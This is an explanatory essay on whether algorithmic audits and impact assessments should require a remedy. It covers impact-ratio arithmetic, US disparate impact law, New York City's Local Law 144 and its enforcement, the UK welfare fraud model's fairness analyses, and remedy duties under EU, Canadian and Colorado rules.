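# Should algorithmic audits and impact assessments require a remedy, and what would that demand of firms?

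## Audits, impact assessments and how a disparity is measured

Algorithmic audits and algorithmic impact assessments are two ways of finding out how an automated decision system affects people. Such systems score, rank or filter people to shortlist job applicants, price insurance, screen loan applications and inform decisions about probation. An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria, often by an outside party and often after the system is in use. An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects, which the organisation that builds or uses the system usually makes before deploying it. Lawmakers in the United States, Canada and the European Union have proposed or adopted requirements for both, and a common purpose is to learn whether a system serves one group worse than another.

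An audit can reveal a disparity, which is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unlawful. A Brookings Institution report on algorithmic bias describes one in software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by their average health care costs. Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, so their costs were lower and the software underestimated their needs. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients it recommended for extra care, but would have made up 46.5 per cent with an unbiased algorithm. Nobody designed the software to do this, and by the time researchers found the problem, hospitals were using this and similar algorithms to manage care for 200 million people.

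### Who examines, when and against what

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of what algorithmic governance can learn from impact assessment in other fields, describes auditing as comparing how a system works with a benchmark and judging whether any departure is acceptable or justified. The benchmark may be the developer's own technical description, a contract term, an industry standard or a regulation. Auditors differ in their ties to the company. A first-party auditor works inside it and reports to its managers. A second-party auditor is an outside contractor who can see the system's inner workings and answers mainly to the client. A third-party auditor has no formal tie to the company, sees only the system's outputs, and usually writes for the public. The news organisation ProPublica acted as a third-party auditor when it used historical records from Broward County,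 Florida, to analyse COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

An impact assessment starts from the people a system may affect. Assessors describe the planned system, estimate its effects, compare them with the effects of alternatives (including not going ahead) and assign responsibility for dealing with the system's effects. There is often no fixed standard to pass, so assessors must first decide which effects count. Data & Society distinguishes the impact, which an assessor can measure, from the harm, which a person suffers. In a hiring algorithm, for example, different error rates for men and women are an impact, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm. An assessment is typically meant for an authority that has to make a decision about the project, though some are never shared outside the company that paid for them.

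What an audit or impact assessment can achieve depends on when it is done. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that a study made before launch can still change the design but has to rely on prediction, while one made afterwards can draw on real outcomes. By then, the system has already made decisions about people.

These terms are used more loosely than their definitions suggest. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on social media audits, adopts a definition of an audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests, which could equally describe an impact assessment. The label on a law is therefore a poor guide to its content. The label "audit" is also a poor guide to quality. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, warns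 of "audit washing", where a weak audit gives a system undeserved credibility.

### Why accountability needs a forum

Neither document changes a system by itself. Watkins and colleagues write that an impact assessment "does nothing to mitigate or directly address identified harms"; it supplies information that somebody else can act on. Researchers in this field usually call that somebody the forum, following the sociologist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For an automated system, the actor is either the developer (the company that builds or sells it) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people). The forum might be a regulator or a court.

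In one example from environmental law, Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014. Its consultants surveyed the soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling, and recommended ways to limit the damage. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, invited public comment on the study before it issued a permit. Such an agency can ask for changes, delay the permit or refuse it.

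A company that commissions a human rights impact assessment of its own business receives a report and then chooses which findings to address and how, so it is both actor and forum. Data & Society therefore argues that voluntary auditing, however thorough, is not accountability. An outside forum can also fail if it is "toothless", Data & Society's word for lacking the power to order a change.

Sources disagree about whether publicity can replace such power. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) holds that accountability must include sanctions, and presents a scheme in which the sanction is advocacy: auditors tell an audience what they found, and the reaction may bring about change. Data & Society is more doubtful, since public attention is fickle, has no legal force and tends to produce voluntary changes that leave a system's structure alone. It does credit outside studies such as Gender Shades,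 which compared the accuracy of commercial facial recognition across race and gender, with helping to push some technology companies into setting up internal checks. But publicity works only on the systems that outsiders choose and manage to test.

A forum also has to decide what the evidence means. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff screen child welfare calls, went through procurement reviews, internal audits, a fairness audit, an ethics audit and a critical study by an outside social scientist. The examiners used different methods and often reached conflicting results. Data & Society concludes that only a body with recognised authority can turn findings like these into a single judgement that someone can act on.

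### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The standard test for unequal effects in hiring is simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who get through divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

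- selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.5
- selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.4
- impact ratio for women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, an auditor can replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the example, the impact ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

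A ratio alone can mislead, most obviously when the numbers are small. Suppose that 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, far below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer had drawn eight of the twenty names from a hat, the result would be an even split, four men and four women, only about 35 per cent of the time. Every other result gives one sex or the other an impact ratio of 0.6 or less, so a procedure with no bias would break the four-fifths rule about 65 per cent of the time. If 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is still 0.6, but chance is no longer a believable explanation. The gap between 50 and 40 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a blind draw of 90 names from those 200 applicants would put one sex ahead by ten or more about one time in five.

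The ratio can also miss a real disparity. If a tool advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.9 passes comfortably, but chance would almost never produce a gap of 500 people. The rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), allows for both mistakes. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical.

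The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the gap. Selection rates of 10 and 8 per cent, the figures in the Brookings report, give the same ratio of 0.8 as rates of 50 and 40 per cent, but the first gap is two percentage points and the second is ten.

### Disparity, adverse impact and unlawful discrimination

People often use "bias" for three different findings, and whether a duty to respond seems reasonable depends on which one they mean. A disparity is only a measured difference, such as 5 of 10 in one group against 3 of 10 in another, and an auditor can establish it with a spreadsheet. Adverse impact is a disparity that the employer has to justify because it is too large and too well supported to attribute to chance, and because a particular practice causes it. Establishing adverse impact takes statistical judgement and evidence of cause. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion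 about the employer's conduct. It depends on reasons and alternatives that an impact ratio doesn't measure, and finding it takes a legal process in which the employer can answer.

Under disparate impact law, a practice with unequal effects can be unlawful without intent to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it and no less discriminatory alternative exists. The US Supreme Court read this doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. Although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are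 "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to the doctrine, lays out the three stages of a claim from the statute:

1. **Effect.** The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. A lopsided workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) the Supreme Court rejected a claim that rested on the contrast between an Alaskan salmon company's mostly nonwhite cannery staff and its mostly white staff in other jobs.
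2. **Justification.** The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Since 1991 the burden of proof at this stage has lain with the employer.
3. **Alternative.** Even a justified practice is unlawful if the worker shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparate impact.

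A screening tool that favours applicants with no gaps in their employment history might advance far fewer women. If unbroken employment is unrelated to job performance, the employer loses at the second stage. If it does predict performance, but a short work test predicts it equally well and advances more women, the employer loses at the third stage by refusing to switch. If it predicts performance and no such substitute exists, the tool is lawful, even though the disparity remains. An audit of the tool would help with the first stage, because it isolates one step of the hiring process, but would help little with the other two.

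Disparate treatment is a separate wrong that involves treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An employer commits it by excluding a racial group from the hiring pool, or by requiring only that group to take a skills test. It depends on the employer's reason for the decision, which an impact ratio cannot reveal. The two doctrines can also conflict. The Brookings Institution report notes that a company that closes a gap by building race or sex into its model may face a disparate treatment claim.

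The future of disparate impact in federal enforcement is uncertain. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been reading the law unconstitutionally, because allowing liability for effects alone presses employers towards decisions based on race. Under the opinion, any rational business purpose satisfies the second stage, and workers need firmer proof of cause and of an equally effective alternative. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC has also moved to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Charlotte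 Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to automated tools, disagrees with the opinion. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the test for software is the same as for any older screening device, namely whether it measures what the job requires. Both views leave the calculation of an impact ratio unchanged, but they differ on how strong a justification the employer must give for a disparity.

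On both readings, the three stages begin only when someone brings a claim, which may happen long after a test result, or never. Until then, the response is largely up to the company. Amazon tested an experimental hiring algorithm for software engineers and found that it disproportionately rejected women. It corrected some of the causes, could not correct others, and abandoned the project. Another company with the same result might have kept the tool. New York City's bias audit law would not have stopped it, because the law makes employers publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum. This leaves open whether anyone must act when an assessment finds a disparity, and who decides what they must do.

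## Laws that require measurement but no action

US environmental law separated the duty to study a harm from the duty to prevent it long before automated hiring existed. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, as the Bureau of Land Management did with Anadarko's gas wells. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act requires agencies to follow this procedure but does not require a particular result. The Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State and predicted harm to a herd of mule deer. A lower court ruled that the agency needed a complete plan for limiting the harm before it could issue a permit. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the agency had to discuss ways to limit the harm but could then approve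 the resort without adopting any of them, even if the whole herd would be lost.

That study went to an agency with the power to refuse. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their automated hiring tools tested for bias, but once they publish the results, they don't need anyone's permission to keep using the tools.

### What Local Law 144 requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

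The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, an employer meets that test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts the score as one of several equal factors is outside the law, so two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit.

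The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit, although a vendor can arrange an audit that many of its customers use. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

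The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The ratios compare groups' selection rates or, for a tool that gives scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's categories yield up to 23 ratios for each tool. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and must count the people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

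An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance. But an employer complies by having an audit done, publishing a summary and giving notice, however low the impact ratios are.

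In a worked example in the city's rule, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Among Hispanic men, 12 of 16 score above the median, and among Asian women, 3 of 12 do. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, less than half the four-fifths threshold. These groups are small, and a careful auditor would want more data before drawing a conclusion, but the rule doesn't require a conclusion. The example ends with the table of results, and the employer has met its duty once it posts the figures.

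DCWP confirms this reading in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions. Asked whether employers must stop using a tool if its audit seems to indicate a disparate impact, the department replies that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results, and reminds employers that federal, state and city laws still prohibit discrimination. On its complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice. It refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP can therefore demand an audit but has no power to act on what it reveals, and the Commission, which can act on discrimination, has no automatic right to see it.

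Some press coverage has called the law a failure, which could mean any of three things: employers don't have their tools audited, the audits are too weak to detect disparities, or sound audits detect disparities and nobody acts on them. Stricter enforcement would produce some of the missing audits, and better technical standards would improve the weak ones, but neither would require anyone to act on the disparities that a sound audit finds.

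### Missing audits

Wright and colleagues looked for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Because Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs, the rates may differ in other parts of the labour market.

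The missing audits do not prove that 95 per cent of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may be in breach, but it may also not use such a tool, or have decided that its tool has too little influence on decisions to be covered. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit somewhere applicants won't find it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

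Gerchick and colleagues had the same difficulty on a larger scale. After more than a year of searching, they had found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures is a reason to suspect evasion but does not show how much there is.

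Employers have a motive not to publish their audits. A rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio on a company's website as evidence in court, whereas a missing audit costs the company at most $1,500 a day, and only if the city notices. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. But some auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A duty to act on bad results would strengthen this motive, because an employer that published a disparity would have to pay to correct it as well as risk a lawsuit. Such a duty would work only if a regulator could find the employers that publish nothing.

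New York's regulator was badly placed to find them because it relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A better helpline would not solve the more basic problem that applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to know a tool has scored them, and so have no reason to call.

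### Weak audits

The audits that employers do publish are often poor evidence. Gerchick and colleagues collected every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They concluded that many were incomplete, and possibly inaccurate, even where the auditor had followed the law.

Missing information about applicants was the most common weakness. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people whom the tool had assessed, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To show how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range in which a group's true selection rate could lie if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

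- lowest possible rate = known selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)
- highest possible rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women falls to 45 / 120 = 0.375 and the ratio to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate rises to 65 / 120 = 0.54 and the ratio to 1.08. The published figure of 0.9 is consistent with both. Among audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had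 the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

The data can also have little to do with the employer. Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. If there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standard. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data, and in some of these the auditor used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants. Random scores will be roughly equal for every group, even if the tool treats real applicants unequally.

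Even with good data, the prescribed measure can miss disparities in an employer's actual decisions. Say that 100 men and 100 women take a scored test and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit gives an impact ratio of 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men. The interview rates are 15 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.33. Employers set their own cut-offs, and the law doesn't require an auditor to test them. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

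DCWP reviewed 32 companies whose audits had already been located by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and it identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, though nobody has proved them. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. DLA Piper notes that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison covers only companies that had published something, so it doesn't show how many others should have.

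DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year and seek technical help. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings agrees with theirs.

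The city's capacity to enforce the law has grown since then. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026. It lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection among Levine's early priorities. Enforcement of Local Law 144 itself showed less sign of change. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet, though it warned employers not to mistake this for low risk.

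Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Enforcing Local Law 144 could mean more and better audits, but it could not make an employer change a tool, because the law contains no such duty. The Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a report on how algorithmic tools affect employees, but it doesn't add that duty either.

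### Findings that nobody has to act on

Some published audits show disparities. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits they examined. In an earlier, smaller set, Wright and colleagues found only 9 such ratios out of 386. These results are easier to reconcile than they look because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. A single audit can contain 23 ratios, so many audits can have at least one low ratio even when few ratios are low overall.

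Some of these low ratios will be due to chance, because some groups are small, but others are harder to dismiss. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The other 59 per cent showed no clear pattern.

Local Law 144 treats all of these cases alike. An employer with a low ratio doesn't have to check whether small numbers explain it, look for the cause, justify keeping the tool or tell anyone what it decided. Some employers may have done all of this voluntarily, but the audits contain no record of it, so nobody can count how many tools employers corrected, dropped or left as they were.

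Even the law's critics have concentrated on the audits. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws:

1. a central public repository of audits, at standard web addresses
2. preservation of old audits when employers post new ones
3. a standard format that computers can read
4. tests for more protected groups, such as disabled and older applicants
5. greater access for auditors to the systems they test
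6. fuller analysis of missing demographic data
7. clear accounts of how auditors combined their data, and measures that reflect the cut-offs employers really use
8. published guidelines for an auditor's overall verdict
9. disclosure of who in the company reviewed the results and how it makes decisions about bias
10. actionable requirements and robust enforcement

None of them would require an employer to reduce a disparity. The ninth comes closest because it would require a company to disclose how it decides on changes after an audit, but the company could comply by describing a process that rarely leads to any. Under the tenth, Gerchick and colleagues observe that Local Law 144 "does not mandate any particular action" in response to results. They then propose penalties for missing reports and a rule that employers must register a compliant audit before using a tool. Both would help a regulator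 find missing audits, but an employer could still register an audit full of low ratios and use the tool.

A British case makes it easier to see how a finding leads to a decision. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the model flags requests that seem more likely to be fraudulent. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model has been in use since 2021–22 and that a caseworker reviews each request it flags. A review can delay a payment to someone who needs it quickly, even though the model itself doesn't refuse anyone money.

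Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then promised to publish an analysis of bias, according to the legal charity Public Law Project in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Despite this promise, DWP's annual report said only that a fairness analysis of the model had not presented "any immediate concerns", and left out the results. The charity criticised the omission in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

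Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The 11-page document reported "statistically significant" disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP still maintained that there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The two statements are compatible, because the disparities may have an acceptable explanation, such as different rates of fraud among the people who apply, and review by a caseworker may limit the harm. But DWP was judging its own model, and nobody outside could test its judgement while it withheld the figures.

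DWP has since become more open. It published a *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis* for the year to March 2025, when it made 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion. The department calls the analysis experimental. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) considers the disparities alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards around the model and the effect on claimants, including delays, and then whether continuing to use the model is "reasonable and proportionate". This resembles the justification stage of a disparate impact claim, except that DWP both defends the model and judges whether the defence is adequate.

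British equality law can also allow measurement without action. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to equality when they make decisions. Like the environmental duty in *Robertson*, this duty governs the decision process and does not require a particular outcome. The Act also bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, but the ban is usually enforced only when someone brings a claim, and potential claimants may not know that a model flagged them.

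More than one analysis found disparities. After obtaining further internal documents, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reported in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model shows "consistent, statistically significant bias". The group says the model assessed around one million people in a single year.

According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, staff retrain the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment identifies statistical disparities. That is more than Local Law 144 requires of employers. But if DWP was already following this policy when it made the analyses that Big Brother Watch obtained, retraining had not removed the disparities. The policy doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be before staff retrain the model, how quickly they must do it, or whether DWP may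 keep using the model if the new version has the same problem.

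## What a duty to remedy can require

A remedy step is a requirement that an assessment's findings lead to a defined response. DWP's retraining policy is a weak example. Other rules are stricter, and two people who both want audits to "require a remedy" may have very different duties in mind. Roughly in order of how much they demand, a law can require a company to:

1. explain the finding
2. adopt a plan for dealing with it
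3. reduce the disparity
4. stop using the system
5. give redress to the people already affected

A hiring tool might advance 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, a disparity too large to attribute to chance. Under a duty to explain, the employer might write that the tool favours unbroken employment and that the employer considers this relevant to the job. A duty to plan would require the employer to state what it intends to change and by when. A duty to reduce the disparity would require it to raise the women's impact ratio above 0.6, and a duty to stop would require it to screen applicants some other way. Only a duty of redress might help the 700 women the tool has already rejected, for example by requiring the employer to reconsider their applications.

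The order is only rough, because an employer with a cheap substitute may find it easier to drop a tool than to spend months repairing it.

### Preventing future harm and repairing past harm

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which are not binding law, distinguish two responsibilities that the word "remedy" tends to blur. The first is due diligence. Companies should "identify, prevent, mitigate and account for" their effects on human rights, according to the introductory text *The UN Guiding Principles*. The second is remediation, covered by Principle 22. Companies that find they have caused or contributed to harms "should provide for or cooperate in their remediation through legitimate processes", as quoted in a later United Nations report on access to remedies.

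For automated systems, due diligence includes mitigation, meaning changes that reduce a disparity in future decisions. Remediation corresponds to redress, meaning reconsideration, correction or compensation for people already affected. A company can do either one thoroughly and neglect the other. An employer that replaces its hiring tool helps later applicants but not those it has already rejected. An employer could also compensate the people it rejected and keep the tool, treating the payments as a running cost. Under the Principles, doing one does not excuse a company from doing the other.

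Mitigation and redress also call for different evidence. A company can reasonably look for a fairer model as soon as it sees a suspicious disparity, because the search does not depend on anyone having done wrong. Compensation is harder to justify on the same evidence, since the disparity may turn out to have a lawful explanation. A law could therefore require mitigation early and redress only after a firmer finding.

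### Explaining the finding

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million users a month in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with the Act and does not look specifically for disparities between groups, but the Act is unusually clear about what the platform must do afterward. Under Article 37(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform whose audit is not positive must "take due account of the operational recommendations addressed to them". It has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out its measures. If it does not implement a recommendation, it must "justify in the audit implementation report the reasons for not doing so" and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

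A platform can therefore refuse a recommendation only if it gives its reasons in writing. New York employers, by contrast, can post a low impact ratio without explaining it. A written refusal gives a regulator a specific claim to test, and the platform's reasons are on record if the same problem appears in the next year's audit.

Platforms' published reports also show the limits of explanation. Nineteen providers published their first audits at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of these audits disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. In one entry of its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), X answered "Not applicable" in the spaces for the timing of each measure, its result, and the reasons for any refusal. That may be proper, for instance if there was no recommendation to carry out, but it means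 that a count of completed reports would reveal little about how many platforms had changed anything.

The form also has space for measures to "adjust benchmarks for compliance and internal controls". A platform that fails its own benchmark could therefore change it, which might make the next audit harder or easier to pass. Outsiders may struggle to tell which, because platforms can remove confidential material before publication. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for example, is a "Non-Confidential Version".

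### Adopting a plan

Some laws make an organisation plan its response before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act does this for certain deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. *Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, requires these deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, so it would not apply to a typical New York hiring tool.

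The assessment under Article 27 must identify who may be harmed and how, list "the measures to be taken" if the harm occurs, and explain how the deployer will handle complaints. A bank that later finds a disparity in its loan decisions should therefore already have a procedure for dealing with it. But Article 27 sets no minimum standard for the measures, so a bank could write only that it would "review the model". The bank must notify the regulator of the results, but does not need the regulator's approval to use the model.

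Canada leaves its federal departments less freedom. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. It must then apply the safeguards that the Directive prescribes for the system's impact level, which ranges from I (lowest) to IV. The department determines that level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

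Good answers on mitigation can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 52 per cent of the maximum for risk would be at Level III, which runs from 51 to 75 per cent:

- without the deduction: 52 per cent, Level III
- with the deduction: 52 × 0.85 = 44.2 per cent, Level II

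The difference matters because the system can decide alone at Level II, but a person must make the final decision at Level III. A department with 79 per cent of the mitigation points gets no deduction.

"Mitigation" here covers more than changes that reduce a disparity. The questions cover matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, and a department earns points for having these measures in place, without having to show that outcomes have become more equal. Two systems with the same disparity could end up at different levels because one department had better procedures.

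### Reducing the disparity

Members of the US Congress have tried to go further with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but the bills of 2019, 2022 and 2023 all lapsed. Each would have required the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to make large companies assess the effects of their automated decision systems. Under the 2019 bill, companies would have had to address the results reasonably and in good time. The later bills would have required them to try to eliminate or mitigate any likely serious harm that had legal or similarly significant consequences for a consumer's life. Companies would also have had to record which harmful effects they left in place and why.

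This would have been a duty to look for a solution. A company that tested several changes, found that none worked and documented its reasons could have complied even though the disparity remained.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, which is in force, calls for insurers to remedy unfair discrimination caused by their models. The 2021 bill added section 10-3-1104.9 to the state's insurance statutes and is separate from Colorado's general AI laws of 2024 and 2026. It covers insurers that use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, or models built on such data. The insurance commissioner's rules must include "a reasonable period of time for insurers to remedy any unfairly discriminatory impact" in a model.

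The duty depends on the statute's definition of unfair discrimination, which has three conditions. The data must correlate with a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability, its use must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group that shares the characteristic, and that outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses and costs. If an insurer's model sets premiums 20 per cent higher for one group of drivers than for another, and the first group's claims cost 12 per cent more, the insurer could defend the part of the difference that reflects the higher claims but would have trouble defending the rest. An insurer may therefore have to remove only part of a disparity, or none of it.

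*Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), from Colorado's insurance regulator, the Division of Insurance, applies the statute to life, private car and health insurers. Since 15 October 2025 it has required all three to maintain procedures to "remediate unfair discrimination, if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". This is narrower than the statute, because it concerns only race and takes effect only where the Division has set the tests. The Division drafted testing rules for life insurers in 2023. The regulation also sets no number of days for the repair, although the statute called for a reasonable period.

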